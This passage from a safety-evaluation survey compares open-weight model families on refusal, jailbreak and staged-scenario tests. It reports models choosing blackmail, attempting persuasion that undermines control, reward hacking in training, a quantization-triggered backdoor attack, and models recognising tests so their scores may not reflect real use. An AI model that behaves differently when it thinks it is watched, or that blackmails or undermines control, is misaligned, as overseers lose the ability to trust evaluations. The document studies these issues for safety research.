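| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 26.2% | 21.9% |

Under jailbreaks, R1 without its filter was the least safe system in the table, but with the filter it was safer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Almost all of the improvement came from blocking, as the share of safe, informative answers fell from 12.2% without the filter to 8.4% with it. R1 with the filter did better on jailbreaks than on direct questions, perhaps because the keyword list catches jailbreak wording more easily.

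On HarmBench, where a higher score means safer, R1 scored 35.0% without the provider's filter and 89.3% with it. DeepSeek attributes much of the low score to requests for copyrighted song lyrics, which few people would count as dangerous. Leaving the reasoning trace out of the judged text raised the unfiltered score by 23 points, to 58.0%.

DeepSeek has an interest in the results of testing its own model, but its figures without filters are unflattering and fit outside evidence. Its 85.9% for the original R1 is close to the 94% CAISI found for R1-0528 using downloaded weights.

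The FlagEval team, by contrast, used official services for most models and third-party hosts for some DeepSeek runs, and measured a rate of 39.6% for R1-0528 under jailbreaks. With DeepSeek's full filter running, the rate would likely have been nearer 4%, so the team probably reached the model through a weaker filter or none. Any filter that did run would have made R1-0528 look safer, so gpt-oss-120b's lead over the unfiltered model could be larger than reported.

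A filter in front of gpt-oss would widen its lead over Qwen3-8B, but it can't explain the 60-point lead that gpt-oss-20b had in the tests by Ri and colleagues. They read the models' internal representations, so they almost certainly ran the weights themselves.

### The Kimi K3 audit

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), a single-author report from Anzen Research, an independent safety auditor, gives the most direct comparison of two ways to access the same model. The first was Moonshot AI's own service, with reasoning on and the company's filter active. The second was the official weights on servers run by the hosting company Together, with reasoning off and no filter.

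The audit ran each of its staged scenarios 100 times. In each, the model plays an assistant inside an invented organisation and has a chance to do something harmful, such as blackmail. The audit also used two public tests, XSTest and MASK. MASK measures whether a model stays truthful when the prompt gives it a reason to lie.

| Measure | Moonshot AI's service | Weights hosted by Together |
|---|---|---|
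| Blackmail in a staged scenario | 4% | 22% or 26%, depending on the scorer |
| Leaking secrets, murder in staged scenarios | Not given | 0% for both |
| Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | 70% | 4.0% |
| Harmful requests refused (XSTest) | 98% | 86.5% |
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | 0.94 | 0.508 |
| Attempts at persuasion that undermines control | 7% | 95% |

The filter clearly caused much of the difference in refusals. Moonshot AI's service returned empty responses to most of the harmless XSTest requests, as a block outside the model would. By the signal detection measures used earlier, the weights hosted by Together have a *d*′ of about 2.9 and a criterion of about 0.3, while the service has a *d*′ of about 1.5 and a criterion of −1.3. The service is much stricter, but it separates harmful requests from harmless ones less accurately. A comparison using only harmful requests would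 still rank the service as safer, because 2% get past it, compared with 13.5% for the weights on Together.

The shifts in blackmail and honesty are harder to explain because the host, the filter and the reasoning setting all changed at once. Changing only the thinking mode raises refusal scores for some models and lowers them for others, so those results don't reliably predict its effect on K3. The filter could have raised the honesty score if it blocked some MASK prompts and the scorer counted missing answers as not lying. Running Together's copy with reasoning on would separate the effect of the reasoning setting from the effects of the other two changes.

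It is unclear whether K3's reasoning was off, because Moonshot AI's documentation describes no way to turn it off. Either Together's software stopped K3 from writing a reasoning trace, which puts the model in a state its developer doesn't support, or K3 wrote a trace that the auditor didn't receive.

Agarwal published logs, but Moonshot AI had not replied to the audit when it came out, and some of its figures don't line up:

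- An appendix describes the 22% to 26% range for blackmail as the spread between the two set-ups. The main text assigns both numbers to Together's copy, scored in two ways, and gives 4% for Moonshot AI's service. The main text is more detailed and probably right.
- The same appendix lists XSTest figures of 44.177% for unsafe requests and 98.000% for safe ones, which match neither set-up.
- K3's StrongREJECT score of 0.048 (lower is safer) has no set-up attached. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.032, but if K3's figure came through the filter, the comparison says little about the weights.

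The choice of set-up also changes K3's rank on MASK. In one set-up, K3 scores 0.94, above Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.85), GPT-4o (0.54) and V4 Pro (0.43). In the other, it scores 0.508, which puts it below GPT-4o and cuts its lead over V4 Pro from 51 points to 8.

### Compressed copies

Quantization stores each of a model's weights in fewer bits, such as 8 instead of 16. According to *Jagged Robustness* (2026), this greatly reduces the memory a model needs, with some loss of accuracy. The paper also cites earlier work in which quantization degraded safety training badly and unevenly across topics. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) reports that quantization can undo refusal training while hardly changing the usual measure of language quality, and that some weaknesses appear only at 4 bits. A host that checks only for fluent output could therefore miss the damage.

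*Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) found that heavier compression tended to make models less safe, but not consistently. The size of this effect in the five families here is unclear, and it could differ between them. Sabotage is also a risk, since *Jagged Robustness* describes an attack that leaves a model harmless at full precision but malicious once someone compresses it.

K3's official weights are already compressed to about 4.3 bits per parameter (1.5 terabytes for 2.8 trillion parameters), and Together ran this official 4-bit version. Extra compression by the host is therefore unlikely to have caused the differences in the audit, unless Moonshot AI's own service runs a more precise copy.

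### When a model says it is being tested

In some reasoning traces, the model writes that the prompt looks like a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, a term that describes the text or the model's internal signals and does not imply consciousness. It is a confound if it changes the model's answers, because the score then reflects behaviour under test rather than in ordinary use.

Agarwal read 100 of K3's blackmail episodes and found a remark about being tested in every one. Two language-model judges found such remarks in 93% and 73%, and missed some because they saw only part of each long trace. K3 quoted the name of the published test, "agentic misalignment", in 42 of the traces and mentioned Anthropic, which created the test, in 53. K3's training data probably included descriptions of the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro made a remark about being tested in 1% of cases.

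V4 Pro also chose blackmail 98% of the time, against 4% to 26% for K3. The audit does not show that K3 is far safer, or that K3 behaved well only because it had identified the test. Of 100 episodes on Together's copy of K3, 91 contained a remark about testing and at least 22 contained blackmail. At least 13 therefore contained both, so identifying the test did not reliably prevent blackmail. GPT-4o never mentioned a test and chose blackmail only 13% of the time, so a model can also score fairly well without noticing the test.

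#### How often it happens

How often models recognize a test depends heavily on the kind of test. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) used a judge to look for signs of recognition in answers to about 100 plain HarmBench requests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) did the same for 3,000 responses per model to MASK's honesty prompts, and *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* did so for responses to its own prompts, which included hints about a preferred answer. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports on work by the Singapore lab Neo Research that used staged scenarios.

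| Model | Kind of test | Responses that treat the prompt as a test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Plain harmful requests | 22.9% | Abdelnabi and Salem |
| Qwen3-32B | Plain harmful requests | 13.0% | Abdelnabi and Salem |
| Qwen 32B trained on R1's outputs | Plain harmful requests | 7.1% | Abdelnabi and Salem |
| Qwen3-32B | Honesty prompts | 0.1% clearly, 5.2% weakly | *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* |
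| gpt-oss, DeepSeek V4 | Preference hints | Below 5% in every condition | *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* |
| Kimi K2.6 | Preference hints | Above 5% in at least one condition | *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* |
| Kimi K2.6 | Staged scenarios | 60% | The Next Web |
| Kimi K3 | Staged blackmail | 91% to 100% | Agarwal |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Staged scenarios | 1% | Agarwal |

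Definitions of test recognition differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. V4 Pro's 1% may be partly due to a strict definition, which required an explicit statement that the scenario was a test of the model. South China Morning Post's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* describes V4 Pro noting that a scenario was probably fictional, which might not meet that definition.

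Thinking mode and system prompts also affect how often models identify or mention tests. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) compared thinking and non-thinking versions of Qwen3-80B, Qwen3-235B and Kimi-K2. The thinking versions identified tests more often, by 9.3 to 30.8 points, even though the system prompt said the user was real. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that most open-weight models it surveyed said almost nothing about tests in staged scenarios, and that even capable models stopped mentioning them when the system prompt no longer told them to reflect on their own thinking.

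A model's internal state can also distinguish tests from ordinary use when its reasoning trace doesn't mention testing. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found an internal signal of this distinction in gpt-oss-20b, and the signal was substantially stronger with the default chat template than with two alternatives.

#### Why staged scenarios suffer more

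Instructions for making a nerve agent are equally dangerous whether a tester or a criminal asked for them, so a model supplying them is an important finding even if it identified the request as a test in its reasoning trace. In a staged scenario, the harm is fictional. A model that blackmails an executive after noting that he is invented may be playing along, and one that declines may be giving the answer it associates with a well-known test. Neither result is much evidence of how the model would behave in a real office.

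Abdelnabi and Salem edited the weights of three reasoning models to make the models mention testing more or less often. The edits did not significantly change how often the judge said the models had carried out plain harmful requests, though the judge may have missed partial compliance. The edits did change how often the models agreed to use a tool for a harmful task, such as forging a university transcript. For tasks that name real institutions, the table gives the share each model carried out.

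| Model | Unmodified | Fewer remarks about testing | More remarks about testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |

Qwen3 looks safer than QwQ by 16 points when both are unmodified, but QwQ looks safer by 13 points when the remarks are suppressed. Replacing the real institutions with obviously fake ones, such as "Test University", nearly doubled the unmodified models' compliance rates, to 69.7% for QwQ and 37.5% for Qwen3. Testers who use invented names to avoid causing harm could therefore overstate how often these models would comply in practice.

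QwQ and Qwen3 moved in opposite directions, which fits a finding in *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*. When Qwen3-32B described a prompt in its reasoning trace as a test of its abilities, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it described the prompt as a test of its safety. A single rate of "evaluation awareness" counts both kinds of trace together.

The weight edits may also have changed more than the response to tests. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) identified the individual units in QwQ-32B whose activity is most distinctive when its reasoning trace mentions a test, and held that activity at its usual level. QwQ then almost stopped mentioning tests, but it also refused less often, even on SORRY-Bench requests where it had never mentioned a test. On those requests,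 refusals fell from 56.5% to 46.4% when the team fixed 30,000 of these units, and only to 54.5% when it fixed 30,000 randomly chosen ones.

About half of the overall fall in refusals came from those units' direct contribution to refusing, which is unrelated to test recognition. The missing remarks explained 4% to 10% of the fall, and an internal sense of being tested could explain at most another 39% to 47%. If refusals fell by about 10 points across all the requests, test recognition accounts for at most about 5 of those points. On plain refusal tests, an effect of that size is large enough to matter for the small gaps between these families, but far too small to explain gpt-oss's lead over the April Qwen3-235B or R1-0528.

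## How much comes from the base model and pretraining data?

Testers can use the same judge, prompt, sampling settings and host for every model, but they cannot remove the influence of the base model and its pretraining data, which is already in the weights. Studies that hold the base model fixed have found that later training alone can change an unsafe rate by about 50 points, more than most of the reported gaps between developers. Later training could therefore explain those gaps, but nobody has shown that it does for gpt-oss, R1, QwQ, Qwen3 or Kimi.

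### What the developers disclose

OpenAI's filtering of harmful text from gpt-oss's pretraining data is the clearest disclosure of this kind.

The OSAI Index found no account of R1's pretraining data, but the R1 paper describes the model's safety training in more detail than the model card does. DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe and used them to train a reward model, which scores a model's answers during training. The safety score covers the reasoning trace as well as the final answer. OpenAI didn't directly supervise gpt-oss's trace, so a safety comparison that judges traces might favour R1.

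DeepSeek trained R1 with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. In the final stage of this training, it used its rewards for safety and helpfulness only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. It found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking, where a model learns to score well without giving better answers.

Alibaba built QwQ-32B on an older base model than Qwen3-32B's, and *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) shows Qwen3-32B scoring higher than QwQ-32B on 17 of 23 benchmarks. A difference in safety between the two could therefore come from the newer base model, different later training, greater ability or a mix of these, even though both models come from the same developer.

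It is unclear whether Alibaba or Moonshot AI removed dangerous material from the pretraining data for Qwen3 and Kimi K3, but this uncertainty is not evidence that they left it in.

### Refusing and being unable to help

A model can score as safe because it refuses or because it doesn't know enough to help. If a model refuses a share *r* of harmful requests, and a share *k* of its remaining answers give substantive help, its unsafe rate is

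(1 − *r*)·*k*.

Suppose model A refuses 90% of harmful requests and always helps with the rest, while model B never refuses but gives useful help only 10% of the time. Both have an unsafe rate of 10%, so a test without jailbreaks can't distinguish them. If a jailbreak cuts A's refusals to 10%, its unsafe rate rises to 90%, while B's stays at 10%.

Some low scores may reflect a model's inability to understand a request. Latif and colleagues reworded harmful requests in 20 ways and tested the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model on them. It fulfilled 82.8% of requests that used persuasion but only 1.4% of those written in ciphers. The researchers warn that a low score on ciphers may only mean that the model couldn't decode the request.

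Filtering pretraining data lowers *k* for the filtered topics, so part of gpt-oss's low score on biological weapons may come from missing knowledge. This could have only a limited effect in the FlagEval team's test, where 20 of the 120 direct requests were about chemical and biological weapons or drugs. If gpt-oss-120b had helped with all 20, it would have given at most 22 unsafe responses, compared with 36 from R1-0528. This calculation doesn't include any effect of the other harmful text that OpenAI's filter removed.

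Later training can change *k* too. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, had several models try to trick a simulated victim with a phishing attack. DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which share a base model, both went along with the attack in all 200 conversations. Llama 3.3 graded their social engineering skills from 0 to 5, and R1 averaged 2.89 to V3's 2.17. Since neither model ever declined, the difference is in how well they carried out the attack. The scores are rough because Llama 3.3 was also one of the tested models.

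### Why matching the test settings can't help

Let U(*b*, *t*) be the unsafe rate of a model with base model *b* and later training *t*. With D and O for DeepSeek's and OpenAI's base models, and *d* and *o* for their later training, the gap between R1 and gpt-oss is

U(D, *d*) − U(O, *o*) = [U(D, *d*) − U(D, *o*)] + [U(D, *o*) − U(O, *o*)].

The first bracket is the effect of replacing DeepSeek's training with OpenAI's on DeepSeek's base model. The second is the effect of changing the base model while keeping OpenAI's training. Both brackets contain U(D, *o*), the unsafe rate of DeepSeek's base model after OpenAI's training, but no such model exists.

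In the FlagEval test of direct requests, the gap was 28.3 points (30.0% against 1.7%). If the missing model would score 5%, later training accounts for 25 points and the base model for 3.3. If it would score 25%, later training accounts for 5 points and the base model for 23.3. The published scores fit both cases equally well. A better judge or a fairer prompt would measure the two existing models more accurately, but the missing model's score would still be unknown.

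Researchers come closer to separating the base model's effect from that of later training when they give several base models the same later training, or give one base model several kinds of later training.

### The same reasoning data on different base models

DeepSeek made six smaller reasoning models by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. It trained four Qwen models and two Llama models on reasoning examples from R1. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that there were about 800,000 examples. Differences between the six should therefore come mostly from the models DeepSeek started with.

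Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeChain*, tested all six models on 310 plain harmful requests from StrongREJECT and 250 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, with greedy decoding and Llama Guard as the judge. They report the share of safe responses, and the table gives the share of unsafe ones.

| Model | Starting model | Unsafe, plain requests | Unsafe, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 80.8% | 51.2% |
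| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 63.6% | 50.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 53.4% | 51.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 57.2% | 45.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 44.7% | 32.8% |
| R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 15.3% | 37.2% |

The models closest in size are the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Llama was safer by 10 points on plain requests, and the two were level on jailbreaks. This Qwen model specialises in maths, so the 10-point gap may not hold for the general Qwen models. In *SafeRBench*, Gao and colleagues scored the same pair less than 2 points apart on a 100-point scale.

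All six distilled models score between 33.75 and 42.30 on that scale, while Qwen3 models of different sizes range from 37.08 to 76.41. At 8 billion parameters, the distilled Llama scores 40.04 and Qwen3-8B scores 66.56. Training on the same reasoning data seems to have left quite different starting models about equally unsafe.

R1 was much safer than its distilled copies on plain requests. Two possible reasons are that R1 is larger and that its training included a safety reward whose full effect didn't pass to the models that learned from its reasoning. Jiang and colleagues also took R1's sampling settings from DeepSeek's official service, so they may have run R1 there, where a filter could have made it look safer.

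#### Llama before and after distillation

The 70-billion-parameter model can be compared directly with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the model DeepSeek started from. Zhou and colleagues ran both, along with V3 and R1, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each response gave any help. The table shows the rate of unsafe responses for each model.

| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | DeepSeek-V3 | R1 |
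|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy violations (5,694 requests) | 47.1% | 54.0% | 61.2% | 48.4% |
| Help with cyberattacks (377) | 72.9% | 77.7% | 85.4% | 92.6% |
| Misuse of a code interpreter (500) | 29.6% | 56.8% | 17.8% | 50.4% |
| Phishing conversations (200) | 96.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Distillation made Llama less safe on all four tests. The increases on policy violations and code misuse are too large to be chance, but the 4.8-point increase on cyberattacks could be. Zhou and colleagues think the extra training damaged Llama's safety training, which fits earlier research on fine-tuning. The distilled model also refused slightly more harmless requests than Llama did (13 of 250 against 8), so it hadn't just become more willing to answer everything.

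Jiang and colleagues compared the models in pairs, using GPT-4o to choose the safer response. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct won 45.7% of 350 pairs against the distilled model, which seems to have won 32.3%. The distilled model won 76.6% of its comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B, the base model for both. Distillation seems to have removed some of Llama's safety training but not all of it.

Tests in Chinese gave mixed results. Zhang and colleagues, at the telecoms company China Unicom, tested the six distilled models and the models the team named as their starting points. They measured how often each model identified risky content in multiple-choice questions, and how often it gave a harmful answer to a risky question.

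| Distilled model | Risky content recognised, before and after | Harmful answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 51.5%, 54.4% | 15.8%, 7.1% |
| Qwen-7B | 70.0%, 66.5% | 7.1%, 3.0% |
| Llama-8B | 69.2%, 76.5% | 3.7%, 3.0% |
| Qwen-14B | 91.6%, 81.9% | 0.0%, 1.3% |
| Qwen-32B | 87.7%, 82.1% | 0.0%, 0.9% |
| Llama-70B | 87.4%, 82.6% | 6.9%, 3.5% |

The 70-billion-parameter Llama got worse at recognising risky content after distillation but gave half as many harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Chinese examples in DeepSeek's data helped the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which had seen little Chinese in pretraining, and the same might be true of the larger model. So distillation can look harmful or helpful depending on the test's language and the metric.

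Sources also disagree about which models distillation started from. Zhang and colleagues list instruction-trained models in all six cases, while Jiang and colleagues list plain base models for all but the 70-billion-parameter Llama. If Jiang and colleagues are right, the other five never had the safety training that distillation supposedly damaged, and the large fall in recognition for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen would be a difference between two models trained from the same base model. Only the 70-billion-parameter comparison avoids this problem.

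For the five families, distillation shows that models trained on R1's reasoning data can have widely different safety scores. It doesn't show how much of R1's own score comes from DeepSeek-V3-Base, because DeepSeek trained R1 by a different and longer process. It is even less informative about gpt-oss, because no one has published a safety comparison between base models with filtered and unfiltered pretraining data after training both on R1's data.

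### One base model with different training

The developers of OLMo 3 released the weights from several stages of training. Latif and colleagues tested twelve versions with 7 billion parameters, all from one base model, with the same judge. Two main branches, Instruct and Think, went through the same sequence of stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers.
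2. Preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers.
3. Reinforcement learning.

Five other versions, called RL-Zero, had reinforcement learning without the first two stages. The table gives unsafe rates for final answers.

| Version | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after preference training | 5.3% | 8.9% |
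| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after preference training | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| RL-Zero, instruction following | 10.3% | 13.9% |
| RL-Zero, mixed tasks | 20.2% | 25.8% |
| RL-Zero, code | 25.7% | 32.8% |
| RL-Zero, maths | 35.1% | 39.2% |
| RL-Zero, general tasks | 55.7% | 59.3% |

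With the base model fixed, the unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench ranges from 3.0% to 55.7%. All the models share the same pretraining data, so it can't account for any of this spread. The base model's own score is less comparable with the rest because Latif and colleagues ran it without a chat template.

The safest version on both tests is the Instruct model after supervised fine-tuning, two stages before the final model. Preference training then raised the unsafe rate in both branches, and reinforcement learning only partly reversed the increase for Instruct on SORRY-Bench. A developer can therefore lose some of the benefit of substantial early safety training when it later trains the model for something else.

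The RL-Zero rows are harder to explain. The version trained on general tasks was less safe than the base model, perhaps because it got better at answering without learning to refuse. The version trained to follow instructions was much safer than the base model, at 10.3%, although its label gives no sign of safety training. It may have learned to meet formatting demands while providing little harmful content, but this is a guess.

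OLMo isn't one of the five families, and a 7-billion-parameter model may respond to training differently from one of R1's size. The OLMo results show what later training can do, but not what it did to Qwen3 or Kimi.

#### Closer evidence on R1 and QwQ

DeepSeek made R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base by reinforcement learning alone before developing R1, a path similar to OLMo's. Testing V3, R1-Zero and R1 under identical settings would apply the OLMo design to one of the five families.

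DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a base model but differ in safety. In DeepSeek's own tests without a filter, R1's jailbreak success rate was 49.5 points higher than V3's. Zhou and colleagues found R1 33 points less safe than V3 on code misuse but about 13 points safer on policy violations.

The best comparison for QwQ is NovaSky-AI's Sky-T1-32B-Flash. According to Jiang and colleagues, both Sky-T1 and the preview version of QwQ started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The QwQ preview gave unsafe responses to 2.9% of plain requests and 36.0% of jailbreaks, compared with 48.6% and 49.6% for Sky-T1.

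Judge errors can't fully explain the 46-point gap on plain requests. Llama Guard agreed with human labels on 88.2% of 272 responses from reasoning models, so by the 2*e* limit its errors could create a gap of at most about 24 points. Differences in base model can't explain the gap either, so most of it must come from what the two developers did afterwards. The released QwQ-32B may behave differently from the preview, because Qwen describes it as built on Qwen2.5-32B, without "Instruct".

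#### VibeThinker and its real base model

Latif and colleagues present VibeThinker-3B as another case of one base model with two kinds of training. They report that it gave unsafe responses 15.4% of the time, compared with 10.5% for Qwen2.5-3B, which they call the model it was trained from. (The 10.5% may be a typing error. Qwen2.5-3B scored 5.5% and 14.6% on two equal halves of the test, which average 10.05%. The gap is about 5 points either way.)

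*VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Chinese company Sina Weibo, states that its developers built VibeThinker on a different base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, which is specialised in programming. The comparison therefore changes both the base model and the later training, so the 5 points can't be credited to reasoning training alone.

Sina Weibo's smaller model, VibeThinker-1.5B, allows a cleaner comparison because it shares a base model with one trained by a different company. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) names Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as its base, and Jiang and colleagues list the same base for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Latif and colleagues found the two models about equally unsafe.

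| Model | Base model | AILuminate | SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 54.5% | 53.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 55.2% | 58.2% |
| VibeThinker-3B | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 18.3% | 14.5% |

The match in the first two rows could come from a shared base model, or from both developers training mainly for reasoning and doing little to teach refusal. In the third row, Sina Weibo's two models differ by 36 points on one test and 39 on the other, so a developer's name predicts safety poorly. The larger model could be safer because of its size, its different base model or its training mix, which includes general conversation. It also often ran out of space before answering, so its rates cover fewer responses.

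### Does a less safe model mean less safety training?

On the evidence above, a model's unsafe rate is not a reliable guide to how much safety training its developer did. OLMo's unsafe rate rose during preference training that followed its safest stage, so a high final rate is compatible with plenty of earlier safety training. The RL-Zero version trained on instruction following had a low rate with no obvious safety training. Zhou and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis, that R1's high unsafe rate reflects less safety training, which is reasonable as a first guess.

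"Less" is also hard to measure. DeepSeek reports 106,000 prompts and 400 training steps, and there is no common unit for comparing these with OpenAI's deliberative alignment. The number of examples is a poor substitute, because very small amounts of safety training can have large effects:

- Latif and colleagues used only 30 training requests, half of them harmless, to produce their safest version of VibeThinker-3B. That was enough to erase its gap to Qwen2.5-3B. The same model graded both the training and the test, so the improvement may be partly specific to that judge.
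- They also cite STAR-1, a project that fine-tuned a 7-billion R1 distillation on 1,000 examples of safety reasoning. Its average safety rate across four tests rose from 45.4% to 93.3%.
- Zhang and colleagues retrained all the R1 models on about 50,000 examples, which mixed safety instructions with ordinary reasoning. Refusals of risky questions rose by 18.39%, and the models' reasoning scores did not fall noticeably.

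Some of these gains may come from refusing more requests of all kinds, as happened when Ri and colleagues retrained Qwen3-8B. The gains still support a narrower criticism of developers. If a model complies with most jailbreaks, its developer could probably have reduced that compliance at modest cost, whatever the base model, but released the model without doing so.

The evidence that later training causes safety differences is strongest when the models come from the same developer. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a base model, so the large gap between them under jailbreaks has to come from later training. Later training may also explain the drop from Kimi-K2 to Kimi-K2.5 and the one between the April and July versions of Qwen3-235B, but only if each pair shares a base model, which is unclear.

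The evidence is weaker for comparisons between developers. gpt-oss's lead over R1 could come from more or better safety training, filtered pretraining data, or less damage from later training stages. The bound on weapons and drug requests suggests that missing knowledge of those topics isn't the whole explanation, and the experiments with a fixed base model show that training could be the whole explanation. Separating the remaining explanations would require applying one safety-training method to several developers' base models and running the same test on each.
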